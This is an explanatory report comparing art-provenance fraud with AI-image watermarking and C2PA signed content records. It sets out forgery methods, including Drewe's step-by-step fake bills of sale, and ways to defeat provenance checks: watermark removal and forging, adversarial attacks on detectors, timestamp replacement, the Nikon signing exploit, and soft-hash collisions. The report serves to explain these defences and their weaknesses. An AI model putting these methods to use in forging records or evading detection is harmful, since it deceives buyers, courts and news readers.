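A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by deliberately adding a trace, called a watermark, that software called a decoder later looks for. The most widely used watermark is Google's SynthID, introduced in August 2023. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google had applied it to more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's technical account, explains that the system adds the mark after a generator has finished the picture, so it works with any model. The paper also discusses when the decoder should abstain because the signal is unclear.

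Other companies now use SynthID. OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also introduces a public tool for checking files. A single check is now more informative because it can cover several companies' products.

A mark found by a decoder is good evidence that a tool from one of these companies made or changed the file, but it does not show that the scene is invented. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the check covers images Google's AI has edited as well as generated, so a real photograph with a small AI edit may carry the same mark as a fully generated one.

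If the decoder finds no watermark, the checker learns almost nothing about the image's origin. The image may be a photograph, it may come from a generator that adds no watermark, of the kind anyone can run at home, or it may have lost its watermark. Watermarks can survive some ordinary changes, and InfoQ (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they can survive a screenshot better than metadata does. But Google acknowledges in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

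#### Removal and forging

Some people deliberately remove watermarks. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that internet users have built tools that they say remove SynthID. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and they conclude that even the most robust watermarks will not stop a skilled attacker. Attackers can also use public checking tools to find out whether an attempt has worked. The Microsoft team recommends extra safeguards, such as using more than one watermark, before a company opens such a tool to everyone.

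Generator traces are even easier to defeat. Hashmi and colleagues altered images with changes too small to see, designed to fool each detector, and the accuracy of all twenty detectors fell below 2%. The detectors accepted generated images and rejected real photographs. Such attacks require some skill and, in this test, access to the detector itself, so the results apply to a determined opponent rather than the average person sharing a fake.

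Attackers can also forge watermarks, for example by adding one to a real photograph so that people dismiss it as synthetic. A detected watermark is therefore strong evidence only if it is hard to forge. Fragile watermarks are designed to break after even a mild change, so they can show that a file is unaltered but are no help in following a picture across the internet. Robust watermarks survive more changes, but they often hold little more than a reference number, which a checker can use to look up a fuller record elsewhere.

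## How do ownership records support an attribution, and how are they forged?

The back of a painting often carries reference numbers and stamps, such as a dealer's stock number on a label, an auction lot number chalked on the frame, or a customs stamp on the canvas. These marks don't show who painted the picture, but each can lead a researcher to a written record of where it was at a particular time. With enough records, the researcher can piece together its ownership history.

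### Following the paper

Suppose a researcher finds a London gallery's label on the back of an abstract painting, with a stock number but no date. If the gallery's stock books survive in an archive, the entry for that number may give the picture's title, size, date of sale and buyer. The buyer's family may still have the invoice. An exhibition catalogue from a few years later may list a picture with the same title and name the buyer as its lender, and an auction catalogue may show when the family sold it. The researcher can also work forwards from the artist, and *Tainted Archives* (Carter, 2007) lists studio inventories and letters among the usual sources. The catalogue raisonné may already contain some of this work, since its entries normally give a picture's known owners and exhibitions.

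At each step, the researcher has to decide whether the record describes this picture or another one. Many old catalogues have no illustrations, and artists reuse titles, so "Still Life, oil on canvas" could fit dozens of works by the same painter. Measurements narrow the choice, and a photograph narrows it much more. A label is attached to the picture itself, but someone can peel it off and stick it on a different one.

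Few ownership histories are complete. Carter notes that even modern works often have gaps, and that the record for an old master may be missing centuries, so a gap alone is not a sign of fraud.

### What makes a link strong

Kastenhofer's *The logic of archival authenticity* explains how ISO 15489, the international standard for managing records, describes a reliable record. Someone with direct knowledge of the event should make it at the time or soon afterwards, or it should come from the routine running of a business. A gallery's stock book fits this description well. The clerk who entered a sale in 1952 was keeping track of the stock and had no reason to help whoever would own the picture forty years later. A letter from that later owner saying that his father bought the picture in 1952 is much weaker evidence, even if he is honest.

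The records also need to be independent of each other. If the information in an exhibition catalogue came from the owner, the catalogue and the owner's account count as one piece of evidence.

A watercolour seascape at the Courtauld in London shows why motive matters. It was sold as the work of the painter John Constable, from the property of his daughter Isabel, which was an excellent source. But The Courtauld's *Art and Artifice* (2023) reports that the paper dates from the 1840s, and Constable died in 1837. One of his sons probably painted it. Later documents show that dealers pressed Constable's heirs to certify pictures as his, even when the heirs knew they were not. The record of owners may have been accurate, but the attribution came from people with a reason to get it wrong.

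Archivists distinguish between authentic and reliable records. In Kastenhofer's account, a record is authentic if it is the document it is presented as, and reliable if its contents are accurate. A statement signed by one of Constable's heirs could be authentic but false.

### False papers in real archives

John Myatt began by selling his "genuine fakes" honestly, advertising them in the magazine *Private Eye* from 1983. In 1986 John Drewe, a con man who introduced himself as a nuclear physicist, called Myatt and ordered several pictures for his house. Drewe then took one of them, in the style of the Cubist Albert Gleizes, to Christie's, which believed it was original and offered to sell it for £25,000. Drewe offered Myatt half the profits, and over the next ten years they sold up to 200 forgeries. Carter puts Drewe's earnings at between £1 million and £2.5 million, but takes the details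 mainly from newspapers, and the Tate's archivist warned that some press coverage was exaggerated.

The paintings were not very good. They were supposed to predate the 1960s, but Myatt used a kind of emulsion paint first produced in that decade, so any laboratory could have exposed them. Drewe put his effort into the paperwork instead. *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (Houghton, 2003) describes how Drewe might make a bill of sale. Houghton ran the Tate's library and archive, one of the places Drewe used.

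1. He asked an archive for a photocopy of a document on a real dealer's headed paper from about the right year.
2. He cut out the heading, pasted it onto a new sheet and filled in the details of the sale on an old typewriter.
3. He could add an image of the archive's own stamp.
4. He photocopied the result, which hid the cutting and pasting.

The finished document looked like a copy of something in a national collection. A careful buyer might still go to the archive to see the original, so Drewe also planted forged originals in archives. He gave two forged artworks to a fundraising auction at the Institute of Contemporary Arts, said he wanted to research its history and received unsupervised access to its archive. The National Art Library, at the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A), gave him a reader's ticket on the recommendation of a "Dr. John Cockett". Cockett was Drewe's original surname,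 and the address given for Cockett was Drewe's. Drewe also donated £20,000 to the Tate's archive, and The Art Newspaper (1998) reports that the prosecutor at his trial described the gift as a way to gain access.

At the Tate, someone inserted a photograph of a fake Giacometti into a bound album of works that the Hanover Gallery had handled in the 1950s. This still baffled Houghton years later, because a member of staff sat a few feet away from no more than five readers. But archive staff mostly watched for theft, and hardly anyone was looking for readers who added material.

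People trusted the papers over their own judgment of the pictures. Dealers later admitted that they had thought some of the pictures "terrible" but had believed the documents. According to Houghton, one expert on the painter Ben Nicholson doubted a picture, saw the paperwork and decided that he must be mistaken.

Drewe's fraud came to light largely through evidence he had not been able to reach. Dealers asked the Tate's archivist, Jennifer Booth, to confirm that their photocopies matched originals in the archive. She couldn't find the originals and suspected misfiling or theft before realising that they might never have existed. Her supervisor told her not to act without firmer evidence. The National Art Library owned two copies of a 1950s exhibition catalogue, and Drewe had replaced only one. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) explains that the untouched copy lists one Giacometti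 and has no pictures, while the forged one lists three and illustrates one of them. Drewe's former partner also went to the Tate and the police in 1995, with papers he had left in their house. Drewe received a six-year prison sentence in 1999.

Drewe's forgeries also made genuine records less useful. A researcher who finds a real 1950s invoice in a file that he could have opened now has to ask whether he put it there. Carter reports that ten years after his arrest, only about 80 of the roughly 200 paintings had turned up. Someone else later planted papers in the UK's National Archives, which discovered in 2005 that its files contained forged documents claiming that British agents had murdered the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler.

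### An invented collection

Wolfgang Beltracchi and his wife Helene, who sold forgeries in Germany from the 1990s, had less need of an archive because they said their pictures came from a private family collection. According to Meinhof's *Blut ist dicker als Wasser* ("Blood is thicker than water"), Helene and her sister said that their grandfather Werner Jägers, an industrialist, had bought the paintings from the famous dealer Alfred Flechtheim and hidden them in the Eifel hills during the war. The grandfather was real and had died in Cologne in 1992, but he never collected art.

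The story was well chosen because it explained why so few records existed. Flechtheim was Jewish and left Germany in 1933, and the Nazis condemned the kind of modern art he sold, so a buyer would not expect a complete set of invoices from a sale at that time.

To fill the gap, the Beltracchis put labels on the backs of the paintings, made to look as if they came from Flechtheim's collection. The Art Newspaper (2011) reports that investigators first became suspicious when they learned that Flechtheim had never produced such labels. Buyers had no genuine Flechtheim labels to compare them with, and for years they evidently did not ask why.

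The Beltracchis also staged a photograph. According to The Independent's *Time runs out for Germany's master forgers*, Helene put up her hair, dressed in black with a string of pearls and posed as her grandmother in front of several of the paintings. Wolfgang took the picture slightly out of focus, printed it on pre-war photographic paper and cut a zigzag edge around it. Dealers accepted it as proof that the collection existed.

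This photograph is probably the closest precedent in the art trade for a misleading news picture. The paper was old, and the camera had recorded a woman sitting in front of some paintings. The description of who she was and when she sat there was false, but nobody had retouched the image, so a test for tampering would have found nothing wrong. Someone who had known the grandmother might have recognized the deception at once.

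Once a forgery had sold, the sale became part of its ownership history. According to The Art Newspaper, Berlin police believed that Christie's had auctioned a forged André Lhote for £16,000 in 1995. Three years later it sold for $107,000 at Sotheby's. By then a researcher could have found the picture in a genuine Christie's catalogue, but the entry was evidence only that someone had offered it for sale.

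*Rotes Bild mit Pferden* ("Red Picture with Horses"), supposedly painted by Heinrich Campendonk in 1914, led to the couple's exposure. Beltracchi liked to give his forgeries the titles of lost works, so that old catalogue entries would seem to support them. In 2006 a company bought the painting at the Lempertz auction house in Cologne for €2.88 million, according to Artdaily's *Swiss-Based Gallery, Artvera’s Gallery, Helps Crack Artwork Forgery Ring in Germany*. The buyer's gallery had doubts and sent the painting for testing. In 2008 two laboratories found titanium white, a pigment too modern for a painting from 1914.

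Beltracchi knew about this risk. In The Art Newspaper's *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi*, the scientist Nicholas Eastaugh says that Beltracchi analysed his pigments for titanium white, but that it got into his fakes by accident. He had controlled nearly everything a buyer was likely to check, but the family story could not change what was in the paint. A Cologne court convicted him and his wife in 2011.

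### An owner nobody could name

Glafira Rosales, a dealer from Long Island, used even less documentation. From the mid-1990s she brought dozens of unknown paintings to Knoedler & Company, one of New York's oldest galleries. They were supposedly by Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and other leading American painters of the 1940s and 1950s. Rosales said they belonged to a collector's son, who became known as "Mr. X". She said the collector had bought them quietly and the family insisted on anonymity.

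No invoices or letters from the artists supported the story, and none of the pictures had been exhibited at the time. The story also changed. The go-between who had helped the collector was at first said to be the painter Alfonso Ossorio. In 2003 the International Foundation for Art Research, a non-profit that examines disputed works, questioned Ossorio's role, and the dealer David Herbert then replaced him in the account. Both men were dead. Pei-Shen Qian had painted the pictures at his home in Queens. Knoedler closed in 2011, and Rosales pleaded guilty in 2013.

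Otto Wacker had sold his Van Goghs in the 1920s with much the same story, about a Russian aristocrat he could not name. The story works because the art trade is used to secrecy. Many real owners want to stay anonymous because of tax, divorce or fear of burglars, so a dealer can pass off a failure to ask questions as discretion. A missing name also protects the forger in a way that Drewe's documents did not, because an archivist can compare a forged catalogue with another copy but can't look up an unnamed owner.

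### Invoices in the wrong typeface

In October 2022 Andrew Crowley asked Sotheby's in London to sell three stone figures, which he said were at least 3,000 years old and came from the Cyclades, a group of Greek islands. He said he had inherited them from his grandfather, and he produced invoices as evidence that his grandfather had bought them in 1976. Pryor (2026), in *Man jailed as Sotheby’s due diligence foils antiquities fraud*, identifies the dealer on the invoices as K. J. Hewett. Hewett was a real London specialist who had worked with Sotheby's in the 1950s and 1960s, which made the name plausible.

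Sotheby's specialists noticed inconsistencies in the figures, suspected the documents and contacted the police. The Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit* reports that the invoices looked typewritten but came from a modern printer. Detectives traced the typeface's designer to the United States and, with the FBI's help, obtained a statement that the typeface was not in use until 2001. Someone had also drawn the dealer's embossed logo into the paper with a pen or an artist's tool instead of pressing it with a stamp. Crowley pleaded guilty and received a two-year suspended sentence in May 2026.

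Pryor adds another clue that required no laboratory testing. The invoices were addressed to a John Crowley in London, but no one by that name was registered at that address in 1976.

Expert evidence suggested that the figures were not ancient, but according to Pryor the judge seemed to accept that Crowley thought they were. If so, Crowley forged papers for objects he believed were real. Owners of genuine antiquities that lack records face the same temptation, so a forged invoice does not prove that the object is fake.

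#### What a digital invoice would have hidden

Paper records can be tested in much the same way as paintings. The typeface on Crowley's invoices was too modern for 1976, just as titanium white was too modern for Beltracchi's Campendonk. Even a tiny alteration can be visible. Kastenhofer describes a pardon by Abraham Lincoln in the US National Archives on which someone had changed the year from 1864 to 1865, so that it appeared to date from the day of his assassination. In 2011 an archivist noticed that the 5 was darker than the other digits.

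If Crowley had emailed Sotheby's a scan of his invoices, the typeface would still have been visible and the address could still have been checked against a register, but the printing method and the fake embossing would have been much harder to examine. An invoice made entirely on a computer has no ink or paper to test, and its maker can choose a typeface from the right decade. The file does have metadata, such as its creation date and the program that made it, but ordinary software can change or delete this.

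Even before it went digital, the art trade had weakened this kind of evidence by accepting photocopies. Drewe's method depended on photocopies, which have new paper and toner whatever the age of the original. Houghton remarks that buyers who accept them as authoritative could be said to deserve what they get. Planting a forged original took Drewe much more work. He rusted the staples and stained the pages of his forged catalogues, and the police found a clean copy of one at his home.

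### Documents from chatbots

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that people in the art trade were seeing documents written by AI. Olivia Eccleston, a fine art broker at the insurance firm Marsh, told the newspaper that chatbots were helping fraudsters forge invoices, valuations, ownership documents and paper certificates. Wilkins's *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* is one of several summaries of the report.

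The most detailed example in Fakti's *Fraudsters are using AI to generate art authenticity documents* (2025) is an insurance claim for a collection of decorative paintings. The claimant sent dozens of certificates, which the loss adjuster found convincing at first. The adjuster then noticed that every painting had the same description, which suggested that an automated system had filled in the forms. A claimant who asked a chatbot to describe each picture differently would have avoided this careless mistake.

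Others in the trade said AI has made an old kind of fraud easier and more convincing. Filippo Guerrini-Maraldi of the insurance broker Howden said that people used to steal or copy the headed paper of respected institutions, and that AI makes the results more realistic. *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (ArtDependence, 2025) reports a comment by Harry Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns that a forger no longer has to invent a professor to vouch for a picture, because AI can do it. These are the impressions of a few experienced people, not a count of cases, but they are believable because chatbots are very good at writing plausible business letters.

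Checking the files is getting harder too. Grace Best-Devereux, a loss adjuster at Sedgwick, checks documents' metadata for signs of AI, but told the Financial Times that it may soon be impossible to tell from the wording that anything is wrong. FinTech Global's *The rise of AI-generated document scams*, a trade article about financial fraud in general, says that basic metadata checks can still catch up to 80% of attempts, but that converting a file to another format can erase the traces. It also describes AI-made documents with realistic creases and stains. A fraudster who only has to send a picture of a document can generate the creases along with the text, instead of aging the paper by hand as Drewe had to do with his catalogues.

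A chatbot makes the documents a seller holds easier to forge, but it cannot put a page into a bound album at the Tate. It is therefore more important to find a matching record that the seller has never handled. For an invoice, that could be the dealer's own stock book.

#### Histories that nobody meant to forge

Some of the false documents were honest mistakes. Owners had asked an AI model to find their pictures in historical databases and believed the references it invented. ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation* reports that Angelina Giovani, of the research firm Flynn & Giovani, said this happens because a model has to produce an answer and will guess if it has enough information to work with.

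An invented history of this kind resembles an honest misattribution more than a forgery. Asking who had a motive to lie is not enough to catch it, since the owner had none and the error came from software. The ISO standard's test works better here, because a chatbot's answer in 2025 is not a record made in 1952 by someone who knew about the sale. The answer can only suggest where to look. If it cites a page in a sale catalogue, the researcher has to find the catalogue and read the page.

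#### Cases since the report

Recent court cases have involved older methods. Crowley approached Sotheby's about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In October 2026 a Miami gallery owner, Leslie Howard Roberts, received a prison sentence of three years and ten months over fake Andy Warhols. AP's *Florida art dealer gets nearly 4 years in prison* (2026) reports that he claimed to have bought them directly from the Warhol Foundation and supplied fake invoices, while an accomplice posed as an employee of a New York auction company and authenticated works. AP's account does not mention AI. But the police arrested Roberts in April 2025, and art frauds often take years to reach court, so these cases are weak evidence of how common AI-written paperwork is now.

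Image generators can also put a false record of authorship in the picture itself. *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had been adding real cartoonists' signatures to imitation *New Yorker* cartoons. One, of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, had Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the bottom right corner. The model had probably learned the signature as part of the style, much as Stable Diffusion added clocks to its imitations of Dalí. But a reader who doesn't know where the cartoon came from will see what looks like a drawing signed by Loper.

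## Do signed content records close the gaps that art forgers used?

Brendan Loper's signature was only a shape in the corner of a cartoon, so an image generator could reproduce it. A digital signature is a number that software calculates from the exact contents of a file, using a secret key. Anyone can check the number with the matching public key, and the check fails if the signature was copied from another file. The C2PA standard for signed content records depends on this property. It defeats some of the tricks that art forgers used, but not the ones that worked best for Drewe and the Beltracchis.

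### A news photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a photographer covers a flood with a Canon EOS R5 Mark II. This is one of two models in an authentication system for news organisations that Canon (2026) announced in May. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out what such a camera does when it takes a picture:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture. They may include the camera model and a thumbnail, and at least one contains a hash of the picture.
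2. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its secret key.
3. It adds a signing certificate, a digital credential in which an issuer vouches that the key belongs to a particular device or company.
4. It embeds the whole bundle, the manifest, in the picture file.

The camera can also send a hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed record of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists* compares the authority to a notary. If the photographer has no connection at the flood, someone can add a timestamp later, according to C2PA's guidance for developers. A late timestamp proves only that the picture existed by the time it was added.

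Next the photographer crops and brightens the picture. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits, signs it with its own key, and names the camera's picture as an ingredient. The camera's manifest stays in the file, but the uncropped picture usually does not, so the program checks the camera's manifest on opening the picture and then records the result. According to C2PA's introduction to the standard, readers cannot fully repeat this check. They depend on the program's record, much as a researcher may depend on a catalogue entry that mentions an invoice nobody can now find.

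The newspaper may add a third manifest when it publishes the picture. A reader can then open the picture in a validator, a program that starts with the newest manifest. The validator calculates the picture's hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a trust list of accepted issuers. If a check fails, under the specification the validator should not display the manifest's contents, or must at least add a warning.

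The history can still have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash stops matching and the file fails verification. But if someone then signs the cropped picture in a program that does support the standard, the new signature implicitly covers the crop, even though no record mentions it.

### A generated video

An AI company can use the same standard to label a video as synthetic. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains that the manifest should begin with a "created" action, which gives the time, the name of the generator and a code for media made entirely by a trained model. The company can also add the user's prompt and details of the model. If a broadcaster later puts the clip in a news report, the report's manifest can list the clip as an ingredient and mark it as generated. A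 separate code covers real photographs altered or enhanced with AI.

A valid result on this video is good evidence that the company's generator made it. But someone who wants to pass it off as real footage can delete the manifest, and C2PA's security guidance acknowledges that the standard does not protect against this. The standard is much better at helping honest people show where their files came from than at exposing people who lie about it.

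### What a valid result proves

If the flood picture passes every check, the reader knows that the protected parts of the file have not changed since the newspaper signed it, and that the signer used a key with a certificate from an accepted issuer. The checks do not show whether the camera was really at the flood. C2PA's introduction explains that a valid result involves no judgement about whether the information in the manifest is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, adds that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

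The claim in a manifest separates assertions that the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, and the standard attributes only the first group to the signer. In archivists' terms, a valid result shows that the record is authentic, but not that it is reliable.

### Four art frauds, tried on a file

| Fraud in the art trade | The same trick with a file | Does the standard stop it? |
|---|---|---|
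| Moving a genuine label to a different painting | Copying a real photograph's manifest into a fake | Largely, because the hash does not match |
| Changing the date on a genuine document | Editing a manifest after someone has signed it | Largely, but some dates and places are poorly protected |
| Inventing a collector who once owned the pictures | Getting a camera to sign a picture it did not take | No |
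| Planting forged pages in an archive | Signing with a stolen key, or adding false entries to a database of records | No, though an issuer can revoke a stolen key's certificate |

#### Moved papers

A forger can attach a label to any painting, but a manifest is valid only for the picture whose hash it contains. If the picture's hash differs from the one in the manifest, the validator rejects the manifest, although it cannot determine whether someone edited the picture or attached the wrong manifest.

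A file that has lost its manifest is easier to exploit. A service can use a watermark or a soft hash to look for the manifest in a database, and two soft hashes only have to be similar to count as a match. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker can design a picture whose soft hash matches a genuine picture's, so that the fake inherits the genuine picture's history. Young and colleagues guard against this by also requiring an exact hash match before they treat a recovered manifest as reliable.

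#### Altered papers

If Lincoln's pardon had carried a digital signature, changing the year would have broken it. But C2PA timestamps are easy to replace. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. They replaced the timestamp on a signed picture, and validators displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should only make a picture look newer, but that could still help someone pass off a picture of last year's flood as today's.

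The team also inserted a false location into a file from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed it without detecting the change. The standard allows a camera to leave parts of a file out of the hash so that people can later delete private details such as where they were, and the Pixel put its GPS data in one of these unprotected parts. Nobody could have changed the pixels in the same way, but these weaknesses are serious because a wrong date or place is often enough to make a news picture misleading.

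Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works for the US National Security Agency (NSA), examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. They report that version 2.3 and the Pixel incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They suggest putting the time in a signed assertion, where nobody could replace it unnoticed.

#### A camera that signed someone else's picture

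The Beltracchis invented a collection and produced labels and a photograph to support the story. Nobody tampered with these items afterwards, so a digital signature on them would have stayed intact. In September 2025, days after a firmware update added C2PA signing to the Nikon Z6III, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to do something similar with the camera. Nikon aimed the signing service mainly at media organisations and creators.

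PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack got a Z6III to sign another camera's picture without breaking the cryptography. He used a second Z6III, with signing switched off, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then moved the memory card to the signing camera, chose a mode that overlays two exposures, and selected the graphic as the first. He took the second with the lens cap on, so it added only a black frame. The camera signed the combined picture, and an online validator accepted it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

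Nikon can fix this fault, but a camera with no faults would still sign a photograph of a staged scene. Beltracchi's photograph of his wife dressed as her grandmother would therefore have passed every check of its signed record.

Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. Honest photographers were affected too, because the company warned them that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. Drewe's forgeries similarly made researchers doubt genuine invoices. A camera could also keep signing new pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service.

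Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocation. PetaPixel reports that the available tools did not check by default, although Horshack's pictures failed validation when someone turned the check on. Golaszewski and colleagues date Nikon's revocation to November 2025. When they later tested an AI image that the camera had signed, Adobe's validator still showed the signature as valid. Another validator rejected it, but neither mentioned the revocation. An art buyer who kept relying on de la Faille's 1928 catalogue after de la Faille rejected the Wacker paintings would have been in a similar position.

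The specification makes the check optional to protect privacy, because asking an issuer about one certificate may reveal which pictures a person is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal much less. The specification forbids these lists.

#### A stolen key

Drewe's forged catalogues convinced researchers because they were in trusted archives. With signed records, people trust keys and databases instead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a screen capture of a generated image to remove the manifest, strips out the watermark, and then uses a stolen certificate to sign the picture as a camera photograph. A validator can warn the reader only if someone has noticed the theft and reported it. Attackers may also add or delete entries in a database of soft hashes, so the study recommends access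 controls, logs and backups.

The Victoria and Albert Museum could expose one of Drewe's catalogues because it owned a second copy that he had not replaced. Young and colleagues suggest that if photographers stored their manifests in a shared system, a checker could similarly find the original record, with its date, and compare it with a later one. Such a system would have to be hard to alter, and the study leaves open whether one organisation or many should run it.

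### Sixty possible results

A checker may find a manifest, a watermark and a soft hash for the same file, and these may conflict. Young and colleagues worked out which results a checker should rely on. They assumed that a company generates and signs a file in its own data centre, adds a watermark, and keeps databases that link the watermark and the soft hash to the manifest. They then considered what a checker might find after various attacks and errors.

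The manifest check can find a manifest with a matching hash, a manifest with the wrong hash, or no manifest. The watermark and soft hash checks have five outcomes each, including a watermark that leads to no manifest on record. Together, the three checks have 75 combinations of outcomes, of which the study lists 60 as possible.

Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence. In 16 of them, the file still has its manifest and the hash matches. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or has the wrong hash, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A soft hash alone never gives high confidence, because someone could make a small edit that changes a picture's meaning but not its soft hash.

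The proportion is not a success rate, because some combinations are far more common than others. According to the study, most files will probably fall into the group with nothing to find until more companies adopt C2PA. Both reliable routes also require an exact hash match. If a social network compresses a video, the hash changes, and an intact watermark then supports only a low-confidence result. The watermark can make up for a missing manifest, but many files that people share will have lost more than their manifest.

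Young and colleagues recommend that public validators consider showing only high-confidence results, and that forensic investigators have access to the rest. The art trade, by contrast, publishes graded attributions such as "studio of" in auction catalogues. But art buyers, unlike people scrolling through a news feed, have had a long time to learn what those grades mean.

The order of the checks is also a weakness. Once the study's procedure finds a valid manifest, it treats the file as valid and does not need to check the watermark. If someone got a camera to sign a generated image, as Horshack did, a checker who stopped at the manifest would accept it as a photograph even if it still contained its generator's watermark. In four of the 16 cases with a valid manifest, the watermark leads to no manifest on record, but the study still rates them as high confidence. *Trustworthy synthetic visual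 media* treats disagreement between a file and its signed history as a reason to investigate, which seems wiser for a disputed picture.

### When the signer owns the camera

The 60 combinations assume that the signing happens in a well-protected data centre. But the owner of a camera or laptop may be the forger, and on most computers the owner can modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. The hardware usually stops anyone from copying the secret key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using it. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results. Its manifest can still show that a picture has not changed since the camera signed it, but the manifest's statements may have been false from the start.

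Phones are easier to secure than cameras. Android and iOS can detect whether an owner has removed the system's normal restrictions and can confirm cryptographically that the signing program is running unmodified. Some expensive cameras may have secure chips. The study recommends that cameras keep the signing key and program in a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that the owner cannot alter.

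A secure enclave alone would not have stopped the Z6III from signing fakes. Horshack made his first fake with the camera's ordinary menus, and the enclave would have signed whatever picture the rest of the camera passed to it. Young and colleagues acknowledge this general problem and note that designers must also protect the enclave's inputs.

Some devices will remain insecure, so the study also recommends telling readers whether a record came from a secure device. Since version 2.3, released in December 2025, the C2PA standard has supported signing certificates that indicate the security level of the device or service. A validator could then tell whether a manifest was made in a data centre or offline by a cheap camera. But the study found no guidance yet on how to show these levels to the public. If each platform chooses its own way, readers may be confused, and a platform could hide low-security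 records altogether.

That would be hard on people who record human rights abuses in places with poor internet access. They often have the strongest need for a trustworthy record but may own only a device with a low security level. The art trade is a little more flexible about testimony. A researcher can weigh a letter from a collector's son against other evidence without having to accept it or reject it outright.

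### Making a real photograph look generated

Reversal attacks can work even when every record is accurate. In one of the Microsoft team's examples, an attacker opens a genuine photograph in an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change, such as filling in a patch of sky. The tool correctly records that AI altered part of the picture and adds a watermark. A simple validator that reads only the watermark labels the photograph as AI-generated or modified. The attacker can present this label as proof that the photographed event never happened.

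Art laboratories face a similar problem when a restorer has added a modern pigment to an old painting. Young and colleagues propose that validators show a thumbnail of the original picture and an outline of the edited region. Readers could then see, for example, that AI had changed only the sky. According to C2PA's 2026 paper on synthetic content, manifests can already record edited regions for images, video, audio and documents.

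Readers shown the edited region would still have to decide for themselves whether the edit matters. In the photograph of a supposedly cleared fire hazard, the edit covered only two parked vehicles, but they were the point of the picture. Platforms would also have to keep the full manifest available, and the study asks them to let users download or explore it.

The display would not help against another attack the team describes, in which someone gives a real photograph to an image generator and asks for something similar. A detector correctly identifies the new picture as synthetic, and the attacker uses this result to cast doubt on the original. Nobody has edited the original, so there is no region to outline. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. An early timestamp would also help, because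 it could show that the original existed before the imitation.

Attackers can also exploit unsigned metadata by changing the date to make an old disaster look current or a current one look old. The study proposes that validators ignore unsigned dates. It warns that some new laws may make this harder, because they require platforms to display provenance data in any widely adopted format, including formats without signatures.

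All of these remedies depend on what readers notice and understand, which the study leaves for later research to test. The evidence from social media is discouraging, because the people Ide and colleagues interviewed often overlooked platforms' labels.

### How long does a signature last?

A gallery's stock book from 1952 may still be legible today, even if the gallery closed decades ago. A digital signature relies on a certificate that expires, often within a few years, and on validators still recognising the issuer. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. By comparison, US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

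A trusted timestamp is meant to let a validator accept a signature after the certificate has expired, by showing that someone signed the file while the certificate was valid. Under the specification, a signature with such a timestamp can be checked indefinitely. But this works only if the camera or its owner obtained a timestamp, and a timestamp that can be replaced is unreliable evidence for a record that has to last. Validators might also stop recognising some early signers, because C2PA plans eventually to end support for certificates issued under an interim trust list.

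The cryptography behind signed records can also fail. C2PA signatures currently rely on elliptic curves or RSA, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US standards agency NIST plans to replace such methods with quantum-resistant ones. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that federal agencies have a 2031 milestone for digital signatures and that NIST will disallow the old methods after 2035. A war crime photograph signed in 2026 could easily still matter to a court after 2035.

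The danger may arrive before quantum computers do. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the government has not said which systems have the weaknesses. Outsiders cannot tell whether C2PA's signatures are affected. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the two companies also said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

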